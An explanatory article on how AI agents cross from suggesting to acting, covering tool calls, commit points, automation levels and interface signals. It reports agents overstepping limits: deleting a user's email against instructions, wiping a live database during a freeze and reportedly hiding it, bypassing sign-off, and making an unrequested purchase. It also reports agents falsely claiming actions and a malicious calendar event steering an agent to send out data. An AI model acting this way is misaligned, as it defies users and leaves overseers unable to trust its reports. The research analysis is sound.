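# When an AI agent stops suggesting and starts acting: interface signals, reversibility and what users notice

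## What separates a suggestion from an action

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal by calling tools, at least some of which can change things outside the conversation, such as by sending email, moving meetings, buying tickets or deleting files. Other definitions are looser. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into kinds of failure, counting as an agent any AI system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and takes actions toward goals a user has set. Both definitions depend on the word "action", but where an action begins is less obvious than it looks.

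Most people encounter agents in a chat window, where asking how to reschedule a meeting and asking the agent to reschedule it take nearly the same words. The replies can look alike too, but when the agent reschedules the meeting, it changes the plans of everyone else attending.

### How a model's text comes to change anything

A language model only produces text. To let it do more, a developer connects it to tools, which are functions that other software provides. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it needs, and the model receives this information along with the user's message. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format containing the tool's name and inputs. The application passes this request to the tool instead of showing it as a reply, then returns the result to the model as more text.

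Many applications connect models to outside software through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) explains that the application connects to one or more servers, gets each one's list of tools, and then sends calls to the tools the model picks. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the prompt. Under the specification, a person should always be able to deny a call, but no particular interface is required, so each application's designers decide how much of this activity the user sees. Yan describes everyday agents as making calls that users can't see at all.

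The tool list therefore determines what a given chat window can do. Anthropic's *Google Calendar* page, which describes a connector for the company's Claude models, lists a tool called suggest_time alongside create_event and delete_event, so the same conversation can produce a recommended hour or a deleted meeting. Anthropic also documents a read-only calendar connector. With that one, a request to move a meeting can produce advice at most, but the text box looks no different to the user.

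### One request, followed through

Suppose a user with a connected Google Calendar writes, "Can you move my 3 pm with Dana to Thursday?" Grammatically, this is a question about ability, though hardly anyone would mean it that way. It also specifies a day but not an hour.

The model first calls a tool that lists today's events and gets back the 3 pm meeting, its identifier and its guests. It makes a second call for Thursday and finds that the user and Dana are both free at 2 pm. The model then writes, "You're both free on Thursday at 2. Shall I move the meeting there and let Dana know?" Neither the tool calls nor the message has changed the calendar.

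The user answers yes, and the model emits another tool call, which the calendar connector turns into a request to Google. According to Google's *Events* reference page, the request names the calendar and the event and supplies the fields to change, here the start and end times. Fields left out of the request keep their old values, but any list in the request replaces the old one entirely. A call that moved a larger meeting and listed only Dana as a guest would therefore remove everyone else. If the request succeeds, Google returns the updated event.

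That acceptance is the commit point, the moment when a step takes effect outside the conversation. Once it happens, the meeting has moved from today at 3 to Thursday at 2, whatever the chat window shows.

An agent's messages don't always show whether an action has passed the commit point. An agent can write "Done, it's on Thursday now" when it hasn't sent a request, or when Google has refused one, and the meeting hasn't moved. It can also ask "Shall I move it?" after an earlier call has already moved the meeting. If the connection drops after Google stores the change but before the reply arrives, the meeting has moved and neither the agent nor the user has any sign of it. The user's "yes" only gives permission and comes before the commit point, sometimes by a second and sometimes by much longer when the agent is working through a long list.

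The calendar change can also affect Dana. The request includes a notification setting with three values: tell all guests, tell only guests who don't use Google Calendar, or tell nobody. With the first, Google emails Dana as a result of the calendar change, so one tool call both changes the calendar and sends an email, though the agent never calls an email tool. Choosing to tell nobody doesn't confine the change to the user's calendar either. When Google (2018) changed how these updates work, it announced that guests on Google Calendar would have their copy of the event kept current whatever the organiser chose, and that guests on other systems would always get an email. Always emailing guests on other systems seems to conflict with a setting documented as sending no notifications, and a developer whose users invite such guests would do well to test what happens.

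### The three terms

A suggestion is output that changes nothing until a person acts on it. "You're both free on Thursday at 2" is a suggestion, and so is a set of instructions for dragging a meeting to a new slot.

A proposal is a specific action that the agent has prepared and will carry out if the user approves. An example is "Shall I move the meeting there and let Dana know?" A proposal changes no more than a suggestion does, but the user only has to type one word instead of opening a calendar and editing an event. "Want me to sort out Thursday?" is too vague to be a proposal. It doesn't specify the hour, the guests or the email, so the agent may go on to do much more than the user approved.

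A usable definition of an action is a step that changes something outside the conversation and so alters what the user or another person will later find, know or have to deal with. Server logs and similar traces don't count on their own, because every tool call leaves some trace and would then be an action. By this definition, the accepted request in the Dana case is an action, but the two calendar look-ups are not.

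The first two terms are hard to tell apart in chat. If the agent writes only "Thursday at 2 works for both of you" and the user replies "great", the user may have been agreeing with an observation or authorising a change, and the words alone don't show which. Agents sometimes act on messages that were only questions.

### Cases that strain the definitions

An agent asked for a first draft of a budget note saves it in a folder shared with the user's team, and the software alerts the whole team. The wording is still a suggestion, since the user can change every line. Saving it was an action, and its commit point was the moment the storage service accepted the file. Saving a draft in a private folder is strictly an action too, but only the user will see it. Anthropic's help page for its Google connectors puts the practical line later, at sending. Claude can draft emails, but by default it asks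 for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards one. That is sensible for a private drafts folder, but it would not cover a shared folder, where colleagues read the text before anyone sends it.

Saving a tentative hold to a calendar is closer to an action than a suggestion, despite the word "tentative". Once the hold is saved, a colleague or a colleague's agent looking for a free hour may see that hour as taken and book around it. A hold that is shown on the user's screen but not yet saved changes nothing.

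Even reading, which is supposed to be the safe half of an agent's work, can be an action. Opening a message can mark it as read, and a person who relies on the unread count to know what still needs an answer then loses a reminder. Mail systems can avoid this, because IMAP, a long-established standard for fetching mail, has one form of its fetch command that sets the "seen" flag and another that leaves it alone. A name like read_email doesn't show which form a tool uses. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer label it as read-only, but the label is only a hint, and a server can claim it and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool has no label, the protocol's default is to assume that it writes and may destroy data, though applications vary in how strictly they follow this.

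Search queries are harder to classify. Suppose the agent is looking for somewhere to hold the Thursday meeting and searches the web for cafés near a named clinic "for Dana, after her chemotherapy". No file or calendar has changed, but the company that runs the search engine now has information about Dana's health. "Changes something" should include changes to what other people know, so the query was an action, and its commit point was when the text was sent to the search service. The MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call is made, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks.

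Yan's scheme for sorting tools separates what a tool does (read, create, send, spend and so on), how sensitive the data are, and whether the effects reach beyond the user's own environment. Reading a bank record involves sensitive data but has no outside effect. The clinic search is also a read, but it has an outside effect that its type doesn't reveal. Some risk also depends on how tools are combined. The MCP maintainers give the example of a tool that searches a user's email, whose danger depends on what else is connected. Researchers have shown how a calendar event with a malicious description could lead an agent that reads it, and can also run code, to send private data out. Every step before the data is sent might look like a harmless look-up.

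In the remaining case, other software carries out what looks like a suggestion. An agent posts "Recommend moving the 3 pm to Thursday 14:00" in a team channel, and a script that someone set up last year watches the channel for messages in that format and edits the calendar. No person acted on the text, so by definition it was never a suggestion, even though the same text would have been one in a channel without the script. Ordinary tool calls work the same way, since they are also text that other software executes. The model's output alone is therefore not enough to tell a suggestion from an action, and a designer who needs to know has to find out what reads that output next.

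### Older accounts of the same boundary

Engineers had terms for this distinction long before chatbots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers share remote control of underwater vehicles, their sensors and their mechanical arms. It introduced the "levels of automation", a ten-step scale of how a person and a computer can divide a decision. According to a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The table paraphrases their version and applies it to the request about Dana.

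| Level | What the computer does | The 3 pm with Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The user finds a slot and moves the meeting |
| 2–3 | Lists every option, or narrows them to a few | The agent lists Thursday's free hours |
| 4 | Recommends one option | "Thursday at 2 works for both of you" |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The agent moves the meeting after a "yes" |
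| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The meeting moves in 30 seconds unless the user cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | "I've moved it to Thursday at 2" |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked, or only if it decides to | The user may hear of it first from Dana |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The agent moves meetings whenever it computes a better slot |

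Levels 2 to 4 cover suggestions, and level 5 covers proposals. From level 6 up, the computer acts without waiting for approval. The scale shows clearly how many arrangements lie between advice and full autonomy, but it shows less clearly that the step from level 4 to level 5 differs in kind from the others, because that is where the machine takes over carrying out the decision. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but according to the textbook, the levels in the original report were never intended to.

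The 2000 paper also divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the Dana case, the agent gathers and analyses the information and picks the hour by itself, and holds back only from carrying out the action.

Working on office software, Horvitz (1999) asked in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* when a program should act, ask or leave the user alone. Among his twelve principles are that software should take account of its uncertainty about what the user wants, use dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter, limit the harm from bad guesses, and prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly when unsure. His test system, LookOut, read an email as the user opened it, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and chose whether to act, ask or do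 nothing.

The rule behind the choice is expected utility. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal in question. Let b be what the user gains if the software acts rather than does nothing when the goal is real, and c what the user loses if it acts when the goal is not. Acting beats doing nothing when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which puts the threshold at

p* = c / (b + c).

The more harm a mistaken action would do, the higher the probability that the user wants it must be before the software acts. Besides acting or doing nothing, the software can ask. Asking is usually worse than acting if the user wants the action, because the question is a nuisance, and better if the user doesn't. This gives two probability thresholds, a lower one for asking instead of doing nothing and a higher one for acting without asking.

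The thresholds depend on the value assigned to each outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1, that a wanted action is worth 1 and an unwanted one 0. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wanted action and 1 if not, while asking is worth 0.9 if the user wanted action and 0.8 if not. The software should then do nothing when p, the probability that the user wants action, is below about 0.29, ask when p is between that and about 0.89, and act when p is higher. If an unwanted action is merely irritating and worth 0.6 instead of 0, the threshold for acting falls to about 0.67.

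Horvitz used "action" to describe LookOut opening the calendar and filling in an appointment form. By the definitions above, that form was a suggestion, because the user could edit it and the commit point came only when the user saved it. The mistakes he discusses irritated users by distracting them, as when an unwanted window covered something they were concentrating on.

Wang and colleagues argue that most later design guidance for AI assumes, without saying so, that acting on the world "remained the user's own step". Work in the tradition of Sheridan and Verplank did let the machine act, but Wang and colleagues note that it was meant for trained operators of automation with fixed functions. In a manipulator system then under development at MIT, the operator composed a string of commands in a DEFINE state and ran it in an EXECUTE state, with a button for each command. Such an operator knew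 what the arm could do and set it in motion by pressing a button.

The person asking about Dana has had no training and gives the instruction in ordinary language. The agent's functions aren't fixed either, since under MCP the list of available tools may change during the conversation. Horvitz's arithmetic still works, but its inputs are different. The agent can be nearly certain that the user wants the meeting moved and still be wrong about the hour, or about whether Dana should hear of it yet. Much of the harm from that mistake falls on Dana, whose preferences the formula doesn't include.

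## How a request for advice turns into an action

The user who asked about Dana wanted the meeting moved, so the agent could only get the details wrong. Other users want only information or an opinion, and agents have sometimes responded by buying, deleting or publishing something.

### Questions that are also requests

Linguists call a question like "Can you move my 3 pm?" an indirect request. "Indirect Speech Acts", a 1975 essay by the philosopher John Searle, explains why some questions work as requests. A request only makes sense if the hearer is able to do the thing, the speaker wants it done, and the action is still in the future. English speakers can make requests by asking about one of these conditions or stating it, so "Can you move it?", "Will you move it?" and "I'd like you to move it" all work as requests.

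"What would happen if you moved it?" is ordinarily just a question about consequences, because it gives no sign that the speaker wants the move. "Could we move it to Thursday?" is harder to interpret. It's usually a polite order when said to an assistant at the end of a discussion, but halfway through one it may be an idea the speaker is still weighing. "Please" helps a little, since "Can you please move it?" is hardly ever a question about ability, but people often leave "please" out of real requests.

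In five experiments published in 1979, the psychologist Herbert Clark had callers telephone 950 local merchants with ordinary questions, such as when the shop closed, to test how people handled them. Clark argued that listeners use at least six kinds of evidence to decide what a caller means, including how conventional the wording is and what the caller is probably trying to do. A wrong guess can have greater consequences when an AI agent makes it, because the agent can change a calendar, whereas a merchant only wasted a few seconds of a phone call.

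Language models have done fairly well on written tests of this skill. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2023) gave people and models multiple-choice questions on indirect speech, irony and similar uses of language. The largest models scored high, and when they were wrong they tended to choose the literal meaning. An agent that makes this mistake answers when the user wanted it to act, which is safer than acting when the user wanted only an answer. But choosing a meaning from a list is a different task from deciding whether to use a delete tool that is already connected.

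The verb in an instruction can be as ambiguous as a question. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user wants the cause of a programming error and has the agent consult an online forum. "Consult" might mean reading old threads or asking a new question. In the run described, the agent used the user's account to post a public reply containing sensitive code, which the instruction didn't cover, and then reported the correct fix.

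Sometimes an agent shifts from advising to acting over the course of a conversation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who wanted an agent only to make recommendations, but it started rewriting sections of the document. Discussing plans invites this because an editor would also take an opinion such as "The introduction should be shorter" as an instruction.

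### A search that ended in a purchase

A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card, "all on its own", as the journalist put it. Wang and colleagues use the case to show how a request for information can become an action with consequences.

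"Find" is a fairly clear verb here, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The tools probably matter more. A calendar connector has separately named functions for looking and for changing, but a browser agent mostly clicks and types, so opening a product page and placing an order are the same kind of tool call. Delivery sites also tend to show the full price, including fees, only near the end of the checkout. An agent comparing real prices therefore has a reason to fill a basket and go through most of the checkout, at which point one more click places the order if a card is already on file.

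Horvitz's threshold for acting depends on the probability that the user has a certain goal, so it matters which goal is considered. Someone who asks for cheap eggs very likely wants eggs, but the request is weak evidence that he wants to buy these particular eggs now at $31 a dozen, which isn't cheap.

### An instruction to wait

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, it was already archiving old email from other accounts in February 2026 when she asked it to check one more inbox "too" and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message ended "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started clearing the inbox anyway.

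The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about the incident on his weblog and described her screenshot, in which the agent runs commands to trash everything older than 15 February that isn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

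Yue attributed this to compaction. A model works from the text it receives with each call, and its context window limits the length of that text. Every email the agent reads takes up some of the space. When the window fills, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter summary. If the summary keeps the job of clearing out old mail but omits the condition about approval, nothing in the model's input shows that the condition existed. Yue had run the same workflow for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, and she believed that only her real one was large enough to trigger compaction.

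When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", as quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This is weak evidence that the rule was still in the agent's context during the deletions, because Yue's question restated the rule. The model could have given the same reply either way.

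Other instructions may have outweighed hers. Yue had previously deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files. In a later post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* raised the possibility that the agent had fallen back on its instructions for the toy inbox. The archiving job already under way could also have outweighed her instructions.

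Compaction also doesn't explain why Yue's stop messages failed, since she sent them afterward. Tom's Hardware reported that commenters told her OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the word "stop" on its own. If they were right, OpenClaw may have passed her longer messages to the agent as ordinary text.

Accounts of the damage vary widely. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The researcher Kate Crawford repeated that version on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). The agent's apology mentioned hundreds of emails, some trashed and some archived. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, and TechCrunch couldn't verify what had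 happened to the inbox. Wang and colleagues reported that more than 200 emails were "irreversibly deleted".

"Irreversibly" is probably wrong. The commands in the screenshot moved mail to the trash, and Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages* says that users can recover deleted messages from there for 30 days. Archiving a Gmail message only removes it from the inbox. Unless something emptied the trash, Yue had until late March to recover her mail. None of these accounts mentions whether she recovered it.

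### A freeze that existed only as text

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database that a founder's company ran on. The founder had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent later reported that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze". According to Windows Central, it also tried to hide what had happened.

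Yue thought her instruction had dropped out of the agent's context. That seems less likely in the founder's case, because he had kept repeating his instruction and the agent mentioned the freeze when it reported the deletion, although this report too came after the event. The freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had working access to the database. Wang and colleagues describe a typed prohibition as "a request the agent weighs against others". It reaches the model through the same channel as the task and has the same standing.

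Long tasks make this worse, because the model has to get the weighing right at every step where the forbidden command looks useful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it respects a prohibition 99.9% of the time and that each occasion is independent. After n occasions, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which comes to about 10% after 100 occasions and 39% after 500. A user who has watched the agent obey all morning has learned rather little about the afternoon.

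Removing the agent's permission to delete would have worked however the model interpreted the text. But such controls depend on whose permissions the agent holds. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off that production changes normally need. It deleted and recreated the environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

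### What people have reported

Cases like these become public because they are striking, so they can't show how often an agent oversteps in ordinary use. Two large collections of reports give a better idea of the range of cases.

On 17 June 2026, two public repositories of AI incidents held 3,754 records. Wang and colleagues searched these for agents by product name, tag and title, and removed duplicates. They checked the remaining 950 candidates against the linked news reports and kept the 695 incidents in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with a person. Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in a random 200 of these, and the team sorted the descriptions into twelve kinds of failure, revising the groups more than sixteen times. To check consistency, the two then coded 139 incidents independently. Their agreement on the kinds of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93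 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The most common kind was boundary violation, which they found in 261 incidents, or 38%. They define it as an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated, which covers much more than unrequested actions. Examples include Snapchat's chatbot telling a user that it had no access to their location and then naming the nearest McDonald's, and an image generator lightening an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. In 170 of these incidents, the user took part at each step. In the other 91, including the eggs, agents did more on their own, and cases of advice turning into action mostly belong there.

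Boundary violations make up 38% of the incidents at both levels of autonomy, but this doesn't show that autonomy makes no difference. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe only documented incidents and can't be used to estimate prevalence, and they draw no conclusions from differences in size between the counts. They also checked 280 of the entries their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which would imply that the record is missing roughly 230 incidents.

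Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about AI models and agents. They built a list of 23 kinds of failure, partly by hand and partly with a language model, then used a model to label all the posts. This labeling identified 6,623 failure instances in 4,367 posts. The table shows the categories closest to the cases above, along with false reports of action.

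| What the agent did | Instances | Share of 6,623 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Reported actions it never took | 679 | 10.3% |
| Acted on work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have proceeded | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acted outside the role it was given | 52 | 0.8% |

The last row, which Mittal and colleagues call role boundary violation, is the closest match to an adviser that starts acting. The 0.8% figure may understate such cases because the categories overlap. Yue's agent ignored an instruction, took a consequential step without asking and left its advisory role, so a post about it could fall under any of three rows.

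On Reddit, complaints about agents acting without asking outnumber complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. This doesn't show which mistake agents make more often, because few people bother to post about an unnecessary question. Mittal and colleagues say the Reddit counts don't estimate prevalence. When they later surveyed 73 experienced users, the ranking of failures on Reddit was unrelated to how many people had encountered each one. The labelling was also deliberately cautious. Measured against human labels, the model was right about 95% of the time when it flagged a failure, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures.

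One mildly encouraging trend in the posts is that the group of failures that includes ignored instructions fell from 31% of reports to 21% over the 18 months. Models may have become better at following instructions, as Mittal and colleagues suggest. The share could also have fallen because other complaints became more common, since reports of agents running on without progress or using too many resources made up a growing share.

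### Testing agents against what the user allowed

Incident records can't show how often agents exceed their instructions, because nobody writes up the runs in which an agent stayed within them. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, that counts both kinds of run. They open with an invented case similar to Yue's. Emily asks her agent which messages she could archive or delete, and it archives several and deletes a handful on its own. The messages all turn out to be unimportant, so the agent would pass a test that looked only for harm. It would fail AuthorizationBench because Emily had asked only for suggestions.

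Each task in the benchmark has three written parts: the user's instruction, the results that count as finishing the job, and the specific actions the user did not authorize. A run counts as out of authorization if the agent takes any of those actions, whether or not it finishes the job. Zhang and colleagues based 44 tasks on documented cases and produced another 242 by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The pressure might come from a message, a file or a note saved from an earlier session. The simulated environment left the forbidden actions technically possible and always offered a permitted way to finish. A simulated user would answer questions and reject any proposal that exceeded what the user had authorized.

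Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) each attempted all 286 tasks at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and keeps it running from one step to the next. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent went beyond what it was authorized to do. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3.

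Among the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included a forbidden action, almost exactly the overall rate. The rate also barely changed with reasoning effort, from 19.3% at low effort to 19.1% at high. Some agents took a forbidden action and still failed the task. One agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. It searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps before finishing.

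Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the environment contained malicious instructions (17.6%). Whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm made no significant difference overall to how often they overstepped. An agent that avoids dangerous actions may therefore still take harmless ones that nobody asked for, like Emily's.

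Zhang and colleagues' figure of 19.2% is best read as a failure rate under pressure. They derived the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, then put pressure on the agent in each one, and most everyday requests are less likely to make an agent overstep. The measure misses any forbidden actions that weren't listed in advance, but on balance the everyday rate is probably lower. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised is therefore too strong. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so the benchmark provides little evidence about failures like Yue's, which develop as a long job fills the context window.

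Asking the user seems to help agents stay within their authorization. Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing exceeded it in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, and the gap remained after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This is a correlation, and agents may be more likely to ask when the limit is easy to see. Unlike most people, the simulated user also answered every question and never approved a forbidden action. Even so, agents asked in only 31.8% of runs.

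### Actions that never happened

An agent can also report that it changed the calendar when it did not. False reports of this kind made up 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit. In one case, an agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged.

Unless the application compares the agent's message with the result the calendar returned, a false report goes undetected. The user then plans around a meeting on Thursday while Dana waits in a room at 3 pm today. False reports also make it less useful to ask an agent what it has done, which is the most obvious way to check whether it did too much.

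In another 3.1% of the Reddit instances, agents described their own tools incorrectly. One told its user that it couldn't email anyone, although it had a Gmail connector. A user who believes that has no reason to choose words carefully, and might type "Could you email Dana about Thursday?" just to see what the agent says.

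## How an interface can show that an agent is about to act

A transition signal is anything in the interface that shows the user that an agent is moving from suggesting to acting, such as a sentence in the chat, an icon on a browser tab or a card with an "Allow" button. How much a user can trust a signal depends mostly on what produced it. An agent can change a calendar without mentioning it, or report a change it never made, so users can't rely on its messages alone to know what has happened.

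### Signals from the model and signals from the software

A model outputs the sentence "I'll move the meeting and let Dana know" separately from the tool call that moves the meeting. Unless a developer adds a check, nothing compares the two, so the user may see a sentence that doesn't match the change made to the calendar.

The application can also show its own signal. Because every call passes through it, it can hold a call, display the event, new time, guests and notification setting on a card, and then send that call if the user approves. Suppose the 3 pm meeting has twelve guests. The agent may still write that it will let Dana know, but the card lists all twelve people because the application builds it from the same data that it will send to the calendar.

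Users can rely on an approval card to match what happens only if the software generates the card and three other conditions hold. First, the application must send exactly the call it displayed. If the model can revise the call after the user approves it, the card may no longer match what is sent. Second, the card must show the call's inputs, not the model's summary of them. Third, the receiving service must do what the inputs suggest. For example, a card may correctly show "notify nobody" for a calendar event, but guests on other calendar systems may still get an email.

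It is harder to show what a browser agent is about to do, because much of what it does is clicking. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a click is "weakly semantic" but can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. The call contains little more than a position on the screen, so a faithful preview of the egg purchase might have shown the journalist only a pair of coordinates. A useful warning requires interpreting the page, probably with a model, which may misread it. Structured calls are often easier to inspect, but Chen and colleagues add that a single structured call can do more damage than a click.

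### "I would", "I will", "I have"

English tenses ought to mark the commit point quite well. "I would move it to Thursday" is advice, "I will move it" places the change in the future, and "I have moved it" places it in the past. This wording is easy to add, and users already understand it.

"I will" is ambiguous before the commit point. An agent may use it to announce a tool call it makes a second later, to describe an action that needs the user's approval, or to promise something for next week that no tool will carry out. A user who reads "I'll move it to Thursday" can't tell whether to object quickly or to give permission.

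A message that says "I have" can be false after the commit point, when an action is supposed to take effect, or when there was no commit point. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, describe a user who asked a chatbot for a reminder to call someone in two days. It replied that it had set one for 2 pm, an hour the user hadn't mentioned. The chatbot had no tools, so it couldn't have set a reminder. A developer can instruct a model to use the past tense only for confirmed results, which probably helps. It is more dependable to have the application write the "Done" line itself, and only after the calendar has returned the updated event.

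### Modes, and how people lose track of them

A mode is a setting that fixes what the agent may do, typically answer only, plan only, or act. The user sees it as a label or menu choice, often long before any commit point, and learns what kinds of action are possible in the conversation, but not which will happen next. The label is more reliable when the software enforces the mode. If the software withholds the calendar's editing tools in answer-only mode, the agent can't move the meeting. If the mode is only a sentence in the model's instructions, the agent can ignore it, as Replit's agent ignored the code freeze.

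Some products have made the choice of mode less visible. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says that users of that now-retired feature selected agent mode from a menu or typed "/agent". In ChatGPT Work, its successor for long tasks, ChatGPT chooses when to use the browser, so users don't select it separately, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. This is convenient, but users no longer take a small, deliberate step between reading about flights and having ChatGPT operate an airline's website.

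A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats it as a joint breakdown between a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Early research mostly concerned simple devices such as word processors, where nothing happened until the user pressed a key.

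In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, found that airline pilots could end up in the wrong mode by doing nothing, because cockpit automation could change modes without a command from the pilot. It might do so on reaching a target altitude, for example, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. They called the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next "mode awareness".

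Sarter and Woods tested twenty airline pilots in a simulator. Before takeoff, an instructor asked each pilot how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling back the throttles, reversing thrust and braking, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. If left connected, the autothrottle would have pushed the throttles forward again. Later in the flight, the experimenters removed the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The signal's indications vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods concluded that the absence of an indication may be a poor way to show that something has changed.

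Losing track of a system's mode can be fatal. In 1990 an Airbus crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after the pilot put it into "open descent" mode without realising. One of the three ways to enter that mode was to select a lower altitude, a routine action, while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously set altitude. The engines went to idle, and the crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

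The same structure exists in a chat window, though the stakes are usually lower. Anthropic's Gmail connector used to be able to draft emails but not send them, so the worst result of the instruction "Reply to Dana and say Thursday works" was an awkward draft. In August 2026 the company added sending, and 9to5Google reported that asking Claude to reply "can just send the response sight-unseen". That slightly overstates the risk under the default settings, since Claude still asks before sending unless a user or an employer has changed them. But for someone who had turned approvals off, an instruction that once produced a draft could now send an email.

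Old permissions cause the same problem, but more slowly. ChatGPT's approval card can include a button labelled "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that this button approves the action on the card and also allows future low-risk actions through the same connected account. A user in a hurry makes both decisions with one click. The second may matter weeks later, when the only sign that the permission is in force is that no card appears, which is the kind of cue the pilots missed.

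Permissions also differ between parts of the same product. The rules a user sets for ChatGPT conversations don't apply to the shared agents that companies build in ChatGPT. OpenAI says the builder of such an agent decides when it asks for approval. The desktop app has its own levels, which TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* lists as default permissions, auto-review and full access. Someone who remembers choosing "Always ask" may have set it for only one of these.

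Users can also make the reverse error of assuming that an agent has acted when it hasn't, which leaves the work undone. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, five of the six pilots who were new to these cockpits at least once entered a new target and forgot to engage the mode that would fly to it. Similarly, a user might type "Thursday at 2, then" in a plan-only session, close the laptop and assume that the agent has moved the meeting.

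Sarter and Woods's first remedy was to have fewer modes. They also proposed clearer displays of the current mode, sounds or touch cues when the mode changes, and a visible history of instructions and behaviour. An assistant could follow that advice fairly easily by showing the permission in force beside the text box ("Can send email without asking, since 3 November") and adding a line to the conversation whenever it changes.

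### Plans, drafts and previews

Google's browser agent shows a plan before it uses a website. The user types a task, reviews the plan and clicks "Start Task", according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The first commit point may be many clicks away, so this is an easy time to catch a misunderstanding. A user might see that the agent means to cancel the 3 pm meeting and create a new event, which would lose the guests' replies.

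A plan is only the model's forecast. A user might approve "Book a table for four near the office on Thursday" before the agent has opened the restaurant's site and found that it requires a $40 deposit. Google warns that Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share personal information with them. Unless the software checks each later tool call against the plan, the agent can depart from it without any change on the screen.

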